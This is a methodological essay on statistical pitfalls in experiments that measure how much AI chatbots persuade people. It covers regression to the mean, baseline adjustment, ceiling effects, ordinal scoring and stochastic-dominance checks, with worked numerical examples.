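Flipping is harmless when a person's first answer doesn't affect which side the AI argues, as in the debates of Salvi and colleagues or the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. In these designs, the AI sometimes argues for what a person already believes. The average effect therefore includes people who have little room to move further toward the AI's side, so it is a different measure from the effect on opponents alone.

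### A flipped slider with six positions

*The persuasive power of large language models* used a flipped scale and exposed every participant to persuasion. Its 403 American participants debated with a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's first answer. On the study's six-position slider, every first answer was 0, 20 or 40 after the flip. The average rose by 10.4 points, from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it.

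The study had no group without persuasion, so it can't separate the AI's effect from regression to the mean, but a rough estimate is possible. First answers were on average 24.6 points from the midpoint. If people had kept 80% of that distance without persuasion, regression would account for 4.9 points of the 10.4-point rise. If they had kept 94%, it would account for 1.5. Regression could explain the whole rise only if people had kept 58%, which seems low for the same question within one survey. The AI probably did persuade people, but by perhaps 5 to 9 points rather than 10.4.

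The spread of answers also grew, from an SD of 13.8 to 22.2. The flip can widen the spread even when nobody changes their mind, because it confines first answers to one half of the scale and lets second answers fall anywhere. In the invented example, it would raise the SD from 15.1 to 19.2. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the AI moved some people a long way and others hardly at all.

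When the researchers added demographics, political orientation and the personal importance of the issue to their model, the change over time shrank from 26% to about 1% of the relevant variance. A likely reason is that, in a model with many categories, the estimated change can refer to one reference group, possibly a very small one, instead of the average participant. The extra variables didn't remove the regression to the mean, because a person's age or education can't correct for a noisy first answer.

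The study provides stronger evidence on its main question, whether the chatbot's supposed nationality matters. The researchers assigned the nationality labels at random and flipped both groups' answers by the same rule, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally and cancel when they are compared. They detected no difference between the labels and ruled out differences of 0.28 SD or more. That threshold is about 5 points, nearly half of the whole rise, so a modest effect of nationality remains possible.

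### Three ways to use the first answer

With a randomised control group, researchers can ignore the first answers, subtract them, or adjust for them with a regression. All three methods take the difference between the groups' second answers and subtract some multiple of the difference between their first answers. The multiple is 0 when researchers ignore the first answers and 1 when they subtract them, while a regression estimates it from the data. Suppose that, by chance, the AI group starts at 52 and the control group at 50, and that they end at 58 and 51. Ignoring the first answers gives an estimated effect of 7 points, and subtracting them gives 5.

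- Comparing second answers alone subtracts nothing: 58 − 51 = 7 points.
- Comparing changes subtracts the whole starting difference: 7 − 2 = 5 points.
- Adjusting for the baseline subtracts the part that usually persists. If the data show that 0.8 of a difference persists, the effect is 7 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.4 points.

Over many random assignments, all three methods give the right answer on average, but their precision differs. If first and second answers have the same SD, the variance of the estimated effect is 2(1 − *r*) times as large with change scores as with second answers alone, and 1 − *r*² times as large with baseline adjustment. For 500 people per group and an SD of 25, the standard errors in points are:

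| Correlation between answers | Second answers alone | Change scores | Adjusted for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.94 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Below a correlation of 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the baseline, because subtracting a noisy first answer adds more noise than it removes. Adjustment avoids this and is the best default in all but very small samples. At a correlation of 0.8, 360 people with adjustment give as much precision as 1,000 without a first answer. *The AI's Poker Face* used adjustment for its main analysis and obtained largely the same results with change scores, as one would expect from the last row of the table.

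### How asking first affects the second answer

Asking people for their opinion before an experiment may change their later answer, because they want to be consistent or please the researchers, or because the question made them think about the issue differently. In six studies, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared experiments that asked for opinions beforehand with experiments that didn't. The estimated effects were much the same, and asking beforehand made the estimates considerably more precise.

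Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, with six experiments in each of three American samples and 13,163 people in total. They randomly varied whether people were also asked for their opinion beforehand. Asking first made the effects 20% smaller on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%) but typically halved the standard error. Putting more questions between the two answers made little difference.

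Whether to ask for participants' opinions at the start depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 4 points and that, with 500 people per group, the standard error is 1.6 points without a first question. Asking first cuts the standard error to 0.8 but also lowers the estimate by 0.8 on average. The typical total error is then √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.1 points, still below 1.6. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error without a first question is only about 0.35, so the 0.8-point bias makes asking first less accurate. The bias matters less when comparing two AI models, since a similar percentage reduction in both effects would leave their ranking unchanged.

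Jordan and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that people changed their answers to please the researcher. If the first question mainly helped people guess the desired answer, it should have made the effects larger, but 16 of the 18 estimates were smaller. Among people whose answers changed, only 39% correctly reported the direction of the change, and half believed that their view had stayed the same. People who don't notice a change are probably not making it on purpose. The effects shrank mostly among those who described their own change accurately, which suggests that they wanted to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because the experiment itself may have influenced who was accurate.

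None of these experiments involved a conversation with an AI. They changed only a sentence or a few words. Someone who has just debated with a chatbot knows which answer would count as success, but a control group that chatted about travel does not, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of that knowledge. Anthropic's arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, are only a partial check, because few people would change their answers about such facts to be polite. Donations and signatures on real petitions are better evidence because they require more commitment than moving a slider.

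Researchers can measure the influence of the first question by randomising who is asked it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this approach for questions that sort people into subgroups. Asking such questions before the treatment can change how people react to it, while asking them afterwards lets the treatment change the answers. Researchers can't leave the first question out if the AI argues against each person's answer, because that answer determines which side the AI takes.

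### Leaving people out

Some researchers exclude people whose first answer was at either end of the scale. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a text go with successful persuasion. One of their four datasets was Anthropic's, which uses ratings from 1 to 7. They dropped everyone who started at either extreme, because 97% of those who agreed most strongly and 74.4% of those who disagreed most strongly gave the same answer again. They attribute this to ceiling and floor effects, meaning that the scale leaves such people no room to move.

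The argument works at the top of the scale, where nobody can agree more. People at the bottom can move up, and 25.6% of them did, compared with the 3% who left the top. Some of them may well have been persuaded, although random changes to an answer of 1 can also only go upwards. Excluding people at the bottom removes the firmest opponents, whom readers may most want to know about.

Excluding readers who start at either end of the scale can also change the average considerably. Suppose that 10 of 100 readers start at 1, 20 start at 7 and 70 start in between. If 25.6% of those at 1 rise by one point, 3% of those at 7 fall by one point, and the 70 in between rise by 0.5 points on average, the average rise is 0.37 points for all 100 readers and 0.50 for the 70 who remain after the exclusion. Both figures are correct, but the second describes only people who started without an extreme opinion.

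Gong and colleagues then counted a reader as persuaded only if the rating rose by more than one point, which on a whole-number scale means at least two. Only readers who started between 2 and 5 could meet this threshold. Those who started at 6 stayed in the data, but they could rise only to 7. The rule therefore creates a new ceiling one point below the old one, and an argument for a popular claim may look weak simply because many of its readers started at 6.

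Excluding people based on their first answer doesn't bias the comparison between groups in a randomised experiment, because the AI can't have influenced an answer given before the conversation. But the result applies only to a narrower population. The best practice is to report it alongside the result for all participants, as *The AI's Poker Face* did when it repeated its analysis without people who started with extreme opinions and found largely the same effects.

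Exclusions based on what happens after random assignment are riskier. *The persuasive power of large language models* dropped 40 of 443 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country after the debate. The number of conversation turns implies that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one. If each person had an equal chance of either label, a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time. The gap may be chance, but the American label may also have been easier to forget, so that the check removed more people from that group. The remaining groups would then no longer be fully comparable.

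The experiments with elite debaters faced a similar risk, because human persuaders, unlike the AI, were not always available. People assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation and waited longer for one. Hackenburg and colleagues checked both differences and found that neither altered AI's advantage.

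## How scoring answers 1, 2, 3 can mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argued in detail against simply numbering survey answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned the word "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal (ranked) data used a *metric* model, which treats the numbers as equally spaced. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, puts the number of articles at 68.

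The survey shows how common the practice is, but not how often it led to a wrong conclusion. To show that it can, Liddell and Kruschke compared groups' underlying attitudes with the average ratings those attitudes would produce. Two groups with the same underlying average could get different average ratings (a false alarm), groups with different underlying averages could get the same average rating (a miss), and the group with the higher underlying average could even get the lower average rating (an inversion). The same errors appeared when they tested whether one factor changes the effect of another, and when they looked for trends.

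In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) summarise three reasons for these errors. The distances between answer options may be unequal, answers may pile up at one end of the scale, and underlying attitudes may vary more in one group than in the other. They consider unequal distances the most important. But all these errors can occur even when the thresholds between options are evenly spaced.

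### From latent attitudes to average scores

Suppose that the latent attitudes in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and SD σ, and that τ*k* is the threshold between answer *k* and the next one up. The share of the group that answers above *k* is

P(answer above *k*) = Φ((μ − τ*k*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, SD 1) that lies below *z*. The average score on a five-point question is again 1 plus the four shares:

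mean score = 1 + Φ((μ − τ1)/σ) + Φ((μ − τ2)/σ) + Φ((μ − τ3)/σ) + Φ((μ − τ4)/σ).

In this example, the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The scale's zero point and unit are a convention, because the share of each answer would stay the same if we added 10 to μ and every threshold, or doubled μ, σ and every threshold. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, an online guide to a chapter of Kruschke's textbook, explains that Kruschke fixes the scale for a five-point question by setting the lowest threshold at 1.5 and the highest at 4.5.

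A control group that already leans strongly towards the AI's side might have μ = 4.5 and σ = 1. The distances from μ to the four thresholds are then 3, 2, 1 and 0 SDs, so the shares above them are 0.999, 0.977, 0.841 and 0.500. These add up to 3.32, and the average score is 4.32.

### When opinions spread out

Suppose an AI makes some people more favourable and others less so, by amounts that cancel out. The latent mean stays at 4.5, but σ rises from 1 to 1.8. The distances in SDs shrink to 1.67, 1.11, 0.56 and 0, the shares fall to 0.952, 0.867, 0.711 and 0.500, and the average score drops to 4.03. The AI appears to have lowered support for its own side by 0.29 points, although the average latent attitude did not change.

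The drop occurs because answers can't go above 5, so the scores reflect decreases in attitude but miss many increases. Someone whose latent attitude rises from 4.6 to 6.6 answers 5 both times, while someone whose attitude falls from 4.6 to 2.6 goes from 5 to 3.

A larger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 points, so the drop is more than six standard errors. Researchers who ran a *t* test, the usual check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, would almost certainly conclude that the AI had backfired.

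The average score can also fall when an AI raises the latent mean. If the latent mean rises to 4.7 while σ rises to 1.8, the average score is 4.14, well below the control group's 4.32. The latent mean would have to reach 5.04 for the average score to match the control group's, and researchers would then report no effect.

| Group | Latent mean | Latent SD | Answers 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (%) | Mean score |
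|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 / 2.1 / 13.6 / 34.1 / 50.0 | 4.32 |
| AI, false alarm | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 / 8.5 / 15.6 / 21.1 / 50.0 | 4.03 |
| AI, inversion | 4.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 / 7.3 / 14.2 / 20.3 / 54.4 | 4.14 |
| AI, miss | 5.04 | 1.8 | 2.5 / 5.4 / 11.7 / 18.6 / 61.8 | 4.32 |

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* includes a graph of the average rating against the latent mean and SD, with the same three errors marked.

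These examples are deliberately severe, because half of the control group already gives the highest answer and the AI increases the spread by 80%. In a group centred on 3, the middle of this scale, gains and losses would be recorded equally, so the average would stay at 3.00 whatever happened to σ. Real conversations may also change the spread much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the SD of the slider answers rose by only about 5%. If σ rose by 5% in the example, the average would fall by 0.02 points. That is trivial compared with the 0.49 points that one overt conversation produced in the basic income experiment, but not compared with the 0.05 points from eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The distortion is therefore most worrying when the effect is small and the position is already popular.

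Comparing the SDs of the ratings can hint at the problem but can't reliably detect it. In the false alarm, the SD rises from 0.80 to 1.19, which ought to prompt questions. But the SD of ratings also changes when only a group's position on the scale changes. With σ fixed at 1, it is 1.01 in a group centred on 3 and 0.80 in a group centred on 4.5, because answers bunch up at the top of the scale. *Ordinal Predicted Variable* quotes an example in which the ratings of two groups had SDs of 0.76 and 1.07, a statistically significant difference that Kruschke nevertheless considers an error. Liddell and Kruschke conclude that there is no sure way to detect these problems while treating the ratings as numbers.

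### Why several questions may share one ceiling

Many persuasion studies average the answers to several questions, which reduces random error but does not remove a defect the questions share. If three questions have the same thresholds, each falls from 4.32 to 4.03 in the example, and so does their average. Only the standard error shrinks, which makes the false alarm more likely to reach statistical significance.

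Averaging answers to several questions can reduce the problem, depending on the questions, so Liddell and Kruschke's claim that it neither solves nor reduces the problem is too strong as a general rule. Suppose researchers add a more demanding statement, with which only committed supporters agree, and its thresholds are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. When σ rises from 1 to 1.8, the average answer to this question rises from 2.52 to 2.63, because its scale has room at the top for people who become more enthusiastic. The average of the two questions falls from 3.42 to 3.33, so the false effect shrinks from 0.29 points for the original question alone to 0.09.

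Questions that range from easy to demanding therefore give some protection, but three rewordings of the same popular claim give almost none. The basic income index is probably in between, because a person can like the general idea and still reject a specific payment.

### Two films and an argument about the latent mean

Liddell and Kruschke also found an inversion in real data, viewers' star ratings of films. Film 6 had a higher average than film 5, but a threshold model put film 5 ahead. *Bayesian data analysis 4*, a chapter of course notes, analyses six of the films, and its results show where the reversal comes from. The figures give each film's lead over film 1, in stars for the averages and in film 1's latent SDs for the threshold models.

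| Analysis | Film 5 | Film 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stars | +0.30 | +0.72 |
| Threshold model, all films equally spread | +0.44 | +0.75 |
| Threshold model, each film with its own spread | +1.65 | +0.86 |

An ordinal model produces the reversal only if it lets the films differ in spread. Switching to Bayesian methods isn't enough by itself. In the 2018 blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric*, a Bayesian analysis that scored the stars as numbers led to the same conclusions as the original *t* tests.

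But the ratings give no reason to think viewers liked film 5 more than film 6. According to the last model's estimates, about 66% of viewers gave each film five stars, while 15% gave film 5 one star and only 2% gave film 6 one star. Film 6 also has the larger share of ratings at or above two, three and four stars.

Film 5 comes out ahead because the model assumes a bell-shaped distribution. To fit so many ratings at both ends, the curve has to be very wide, with an SD almost three times that of film 1. It therefore extends far above the five-star threshold, and the extreme enthusiasm this implies raises the latent mean. No rating could confirm or refute that enthusiasm, since five stars is the maximum. The threshold model describes the observed ratings much better than a metric model does, but a good fit to those ratings can't show how strongly the people who gave five stars feel.

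A second pair of films also switches order. In *Ordinal Models*, film 10's average rating is 0.14 SD above film 5's (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.23), while the threshold model puts it 0.20 below (0.09 to 0.31). The slides describe the pair as cherry-picked and say that the frequency of such differences is unknown. Two hand-picked reversals show that the problem can occur in real data, but they are little evidence of how often it spoils a study.

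Economists have made a stronger form of this objection about happiness surveys. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) considers men and women who rate their happiness on three levels, with latent happiness normally distributed and possibly more spread out in one group. Researchers can estimate the difference between the two latent means, but they can't use it to say which group is happier on average, because another scale that keeps everyone in the same order but changes the distances between them may reverse the result. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that a model with equal spreads avoids this problem only by assuming in advance that the ranking is the same on every such scale.

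In the AI example, a little stretching of the latent scale is enough to reverse the effect on the mean. In the inversion, the latent mean was 4.7 with the AI and 4.5 without it. We could count each unit of distance below 4.5 double, on the view that opposition deepens faster than the original scale suggests. Everyone would stay in the same order and give the same answer, but the latent mean would be 4.08 with the AI and 4.10 without it, so the AI would go from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. The *median* latent attitude is safer because stretching the scale can't change which person is in the middle. It remains higher with the AI.

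Another, more practical reply to Liddell and Kruschke is that a change in spread is itself an effect of the AI, and often an important one. In the same inversion, the share of people who strongly agree rises from 50% to 54%, while the share who agree at all, by answering 4 or 5, falls from 84% to 75%. A campaign that needs votes would be right to see this as a bad result, and the average score correctly falls. The score is misleading only for someone who wants to measure the latent mean specifically.

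Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that the choice between metric and ordinal methods matters less than whether any single summary suits the data. When one group has more people at both ends of the scale, neither an average nor a rank-based test shows this. If an AI polarises its audience, the full set of answers is more informative than the average score or the latent mean.

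### The same shift from two starting points

Ceilings cause a different problem when researchers ask whom an AI persuades, and it can arise even when the spread doesn't change. If σ stays at 1 and the AI raises everyone's latent attitude by exactly 0.5, the average score rises from 3.00 to 3.48 in an undecided group centred on 3, but only from 4.32 to 4.62 in a supportive group centred on 4.5.

In the model, both groups moved by the same amount, but the measured gains are 0.48 points for undecided people and 0.30 for supporters. This difference is a ceiling effect. Half of the supporters had already given the highest answer, so any further movement went unrecorded. Researchers would report from these scores that the AI is about 60% more effective with undecided people, and they might explain the difference by saying that supporters are stubborn or bored.

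The ceiling can also hide a real difference. For both groups' scores to rise by 0.48 points, the supportive group's latent attitude would have to rise by 0.93, nearly twice as much as the undecided group's. A paper reporting that the AI works equally well on both groups would then miss a large difference.

An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on something else, such as a person's starting opinion. Many interactions depend on how the answers are scored. If two groups both move up, widening the gap between two of the scores can change which group seems to have moved further. But if one group moves up and the other down, changing the gaps can't make them move in the same direction, at least as long as their spreads stay the same. The claim "the AI persuades opponents and repels supporters" therefore depends less on the scoring than "the AI persuades opponents more than supporters".

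### Where AI's lead over humans is largest

The experiments with elite debaters and other human persuaders contain an interaction of the more fragile kind. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed the size of AI's lead over humans. Two did after correction for multiple tests, including the participant's attitude before the conversation. AI's lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, among people relatively sceptical of the policy, and 3.7 points at the 75th percentile.

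One interpretation is that AI is especially good at persuading sceptics. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation that AI leads because it makes far more factual claims in a conversation than a person can. Sceptics may have more objections that those facts could address, while supporters may have heard many of the facts already.

A second explanation, which Hackenburg and colleagues raise, is that the pattern may partly reflect "less room for change among persuadees who already agreed". Someone at 75 on the slider can still move up 25 points, which is more than the average effect of even the best persuader. But if each point takes more persuasion near the end of the slider than in the middle, supporters will show smaller changes even when nobody reaches the limit.

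Regression to the mean is a poor explanation, because it should cancel out when AI is compared with human persuaders.

A rough model shows how much a cramped scale could explain. Suppose that a person's slider position is the percentage of a normal curve that lies below her latent attitude, which compresses both ends of the slider. Suppose also that a human persuader raises everyone's latent attitude by 0.19 SD and AI raises it by 0.41 SD, whatever their starting point. (These invented shifts reproduce the lead of 8.7 points for someone who starts at 40.)

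| Starting position | Gain with a human | Gain with AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5 | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| 75 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 85 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.6 |

If participants at the 75th percentile had started at about 85, the cramped scale could account for nearly the whole pattern, and AI would be no better with sceptics than with supporters. If they had started at 75, it would account for 3.2 of the 5 points, and the rest would need another explanation. If they had started above 85, AI's latent lead would be larger among supporters. Anyone could look up the real starting positions in the published data, but the shape of the curve would still be an assumption.

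The table suggests that if the scale is why AI's gains shrink among supporters, human persuaders' gains should shrink among them too. If the human persuaders' gains stay the same, a general compression of the scale can't be the reason. Smaller gains for both wouldn't prove that the scale is responsible, because supporters may be harder for anyone to move.

The other characteristic was how much participants already knew about the issue. AI's lead was 7.0 points among the less knowledgeable and 5.4 among the more knowledgeable. Knowledge itself may explain the difference, but well-informed people may also hold firmer opinions and start closer to the ends of the slider. If so, the scale could be producing this difference too.

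AI also converted more initial opponents than the human persuaders did, but this doesn't show whether it is especially good at persuading sceptics, because people who already support a policy can't convert to it and so there is no matching figure for them. The data do show that AI did better than the human persuaders with both opponents and supporters. That result is enough for a campaign choosing between AI and human persuaders. A campaign deciding whether to send its AI to sceptics or to supporters would have to assume that equal distances on the slider represent equal changes in attitude.

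## Checking whether average scores can be trusted

An AI can lower the average score while raising the latent mean, but most persuasion studies report averages. Researchers have good reasons to report them in a randomised experiment.

### What random assignment guarantees

Each participant has two possible final answers, one she would give after talking with the AI and one she would give without it. The AI's effect on her answer is the difference between them. Researchers see only one of the two answers, but they can still estimate the average effect if they randomly assign who talks with the AI. The AI group's answers are then a random sample of everyone's "with AI" answers, and the control group's are a random sample of everyone's "without AI" answers. The difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many random assignments would equal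 the average effect. *Logistic Regression in Randomized Trials* (Yasenov, 2026) explains that this result requires no model of the outcome.

The argument doesn't need a bell-shaped distribution, equal spreads or evenly spaced options. Even if researchers scored the options 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20, the difference in averages would still be an unbiased estimate of the average effect on scores assigned this way.

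The textbook *t* test assumes normal data and equal spreads, but large samples make the normality assumption nearly irrelevant. The average of many answers is nearly normally distributed across samples even when the answers themselves aren't, and on a five-point scale no single answer can be extreme enough to change that. Robust standard errors remove the need to assume equal spreads. In the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group, the mean shift of 0.22 points has a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.34.

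*Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* (Sullivan and Artino, 2013) relies on a 2010 review by Geoff Norman, a specialist in research methods for medical education. Using real and simulated data, Norman found that tests such as the *t* test work with ratings and are generally more robust than the rank-based tests that critics recommend.

Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear*, makes a similar case for outcomes with only two values, such as supporting a policy or not. If researchers code support as 1 and everything else as 0, a linear regression gives the difference in support between the groups in percentage points. The usual alternatives, logit and probit models, give coefficients that researchers must convert before interpreting them, and odds ratios are still hard to understand. Gomila concludes that linear regression is generally the best choice for estimating the effect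 of an experimental treatment.

A third defence of treating answers as numbers concerns the simulations that critics use. Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, makes this defence for factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables behind the answers to many questions. Simulations that favour ordinal methods usually generate answers by cutting a normally distributed latent variable at thresholds, which is what those methods assume. Someone could just as easily design a simulation in which treating the answers as numbers gives the right result and the ordinal method doesn't. Robitzsch finds equal distances between options implausible, but finds the distances that an ordinal model infers from how often each option is chosen just as implausible. He considers both approaches defensible for questions with three to six options.

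Robitzsch writes about correlations between questions rather than experiments, but his point also applies to the false alarms and reversals that Liddell and Kruschke describe. Liddell and Kruschke also assume that latent attitudes are normally distributed. Their examples show what happens under that assumption but can't establish that it is true.

### A valid result about the score

Norman and Gomila mainly address whether an inference about the *score* is valid. Whether the score represents the attitude is a separate question, which researchers can't answer by collecting a larger sample. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, makes a similar distinction and notes that statistical analyses rarely assume anything about the level of measurement.

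In the earlier false-alarm example, the average score really did fall, so a *t* test result that detects the drop is correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the average latent attitude fell too.

*The Comparability of Subjective Scales* lists four conditions for treating a subjective score as an amount:

- What the score measures must come in units.
- Each step on the scale must represent the same change.
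- Each person must use the scale in the same way over time.
- Different people must use it in the same way.

Random assignment reduces the problem with the last condition, because it spreads people with unusual ways of answering across both groups. It doesn't make the steps equal or guarantee that people keep using the scale in the same way, since the conversation could change how they use it. Someone who has just read a very forceful argument for a policy may decide that her own support is only moderate and answer 4 instead of 5, although her opinion hasn't changed. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real change of mind by analyzing the ratings alone.

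### Comparing the groups at every cutoff

Researchers can, however, check whether unequal steps could change the direction of a result. They compare the share of each group that chose a given option or a higher one, and repeat this for every option except the lowest, because its share is always 100%. The table shows these shares for the experiment with 1,000 people per group and for the earlier reversal example, in which the AI raised the latent mean but lowered the average score.

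| Answer | 1,000 per group: control → AI | Reversal example: control → AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 80% → 81% | 99.9% → 96.2% |
| 3 or higher | 55% → 64% | 97.7% → 88.9% |
| 4 or higher | 35% → 44% | 84.1% → 74.8% |
| 5 | 15% → 18% | 50.0% → 54.4% |

Let *D*2 be the change in the share answering 2 or higher, *D*3 the change in the share answering 3 or higher, and so on. If the options have scores *s*1 to *s*5, the difference between the groups' average scores is

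(*s*2 − *s*1)*D*2 + (*s*3 − *s*2)*D*3 + (*s*4 − *s*3)*D*4 + (*s*5 − *s*4)*D*5.

The change in the average is the sum of the changes in share, each multiplied by the gap between two neighbouring scores. If the scores increase in the order of the options, every gap is positive, so the average must rise when every share rises. This condition is called stochastic dominance, and the first example satisfies it. With the scores 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20, the difference is 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.09 + 13 × 0.03 = 0.85, which is larger than 0.22 but also positive.

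In the reversal example, the first three shares fall by 3.6, 8.8 and 9.4 percentage points (before rounding) while the last rises by 4.4, so the sign of the change in the average depends on the scoring. With scores from 1 to 5, the AI lowers the average by 0.17, but with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the AI raises it very slightly. A researcher would have to believe that the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" is about five times as large as each of the others to favour the AI in this way.

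A rank-based test doesn't avoid this choice. In the reversal example, a random person from the AI group scores higher than a random person from the control group 48.9% of the time, counting ties as half, so a rank test would show almost no difference where the averages show a clear fall. As *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* explains, rank tests give more weight to common answers than to rare ones, and there is no reason to think that this is the right weighting. They can also put one group ahead of a second, the second ahead of a third, and the third ahead of the first, which would be a problem for anyone comparing AI models.

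### Crossings that arise by chance

The check uses samples, so the shares may cross, or fail to cross, by chance. In the first example, the rise at the lowest cutoff is only 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.5. If the true rise were 1 point, about three in ten experiments of this size would show a fall there. This matters little for the conclusion, because even if the true change were −2.5 points and the other three changes were as observed, the result would reverse only if the step from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" were more than eight times as large as each of the other steps.

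In the reversal example, the rise at the top has a confidence interval from just above 0 to 8.8 points. With 200 people per group instead of 1,000, about one experiment in five would show no rise at the top, so researchers would miss the crossing. Reporting the four differences with their confidence intervals is therefore better than reporting that a result passed or failed.

Schnuerch and colleagues offer a more formal approach. They compare four models of the two groups: no difference, the same shift at every threshold, stochastic dominance, and no restriction. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. They applied the method to a survey from March 2020 in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state's officials were handling Covid-19. Trump received more "excellent" ratings (24% against 21%), but fewer people rated him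 "good" or better (49% against 70%). Because the order reversed between these thresholds, the Bayes factor strongly favored the unrestricted model. With a tenth of the data, it still favored that model over dominance by about 8 to 1.

The crossing disappeared when Schnuerch and colleagues analyzed Republicans and Democrats separately. At every cutoff, Republicans rated Trump higher than state officials and Democrats rated him lower. An AI that moves some people toward a position and others away from it could produce the same pattern, so researchers who find a crossing should analyze people with different starting opinions separately.

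Schnuerch and colleagues' method handles two independent groups and a single question. Most persuasion studies also adjust for the baseline, which requires a slightly different check. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) describes a check that runs a separate linear regression for each cutoff, with the same control variables each time. If the AI's coefficient has the same sign in every regression, no scoring that gives higher answers higher scores can reverse the adjusted effect.

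### The dispute over happiness scales

Stochastic dominance in the answers determines which group has the higher average score, but not which has the higher latent mean. In the false-alarm example, the control group has a larger share of answers above each of the first three cutoffs and an equal share above the fourth, so its average score is higher under any scoring that gives higher answers more points, but the two groups' latent means are equal.

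In *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), a much-discussed criticism of happiness research, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang use this difference to argue that surveys with a few ordered answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. In an extreme example from a 2016 draft by Bond and Lang, people can answer "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In both groups, 55% choose "not too happy". The other 45% choose "very happy" in group A and "pretty happy" in group B.

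Group A looks happier because its average is higher under any scoring that gives happier answers higher numbers. The ranking reverses under a model in which latent happiness is normally distributed in each group, with thresholds at 0 and 1. Nobody in group A lies between the thresholds, which is possible only if its curve is infinitely wide. Because more than half of the group lies below 0, its mean falls without limit as the curve widens, so the model implies that group A is infinitely unhappy. Group B's curve is extremely narrow, and its mean is close to 0.

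In a more realistic example from the draft, 20% of group A are "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In group B, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. A normal model gives group A a mean of 0.50 and an SD of 0.59, and group B a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.68. Group B has the higher mean, but its scores are also more spread out, so below about the 13th percentile, people in group B are less happy than people at the same position in group A.

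As in the earlier AI example, stretching the lower end of the latent scale gives those people more weight without changing anyone's position in the order. One way to do this is to replace each person's latent happiness *X* with −e^(−*cX*), where *c* is any positive number. If *X* has mean μ and SD σ, the new mean is

−e^(−*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2).

With *c* = 2, the new means are −0.74 for group A and −0.76 for group B, so group A now has the higher mean. Two normal curves with different SDs always cross, so some stretching of this kind can always reverse the order of their means. In practice, two estimated SDs are almost never equal.

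Bond and Lang applied their argument to nine prominent topics in happiness research, including marriage, children, and inflation and unemployment. In results they published separately in 2018, none of the nine findings could be established without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

The main question is whether the reversing scales are plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik replied that, for almost all variables of interest, reversals were either impossible or required implausible scales. Bond and Lang had already objected to this type of reply, arguing that people's views on which scales are plausible depend on matters that happiness researchers still debate, such as how much an extra dollar adds to happiness. Asking people how they use the scale is one way to make progress.

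### How uneven do people find the steps?

Kaiser and Lepinteur did this with an online task. British and American participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the 11 options along a line to show how far apart they had considered them when answering. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the SD of the gaps by the largest SD possible. The result is 0 if the options are evenly spaced and 1 if a single gap covers the whole distance.

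Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had an unevenness above 0.5. Three other methods, including a comparison of people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-estimated 28,522 results from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Changing the scores assigned to the answers, while keeping their order, could reverse the sign of about 60% of the results, but only about 25% reversed with an unevenness of up to 0.20. Almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5% level reversed within that range. Results from natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms were also less prone to reversal than results about personal characteristics.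 In a smaller set of papers about other subjects, rescoring could reverse 44% of the results on political preferences, so the problem isn't limited to wellbeing.

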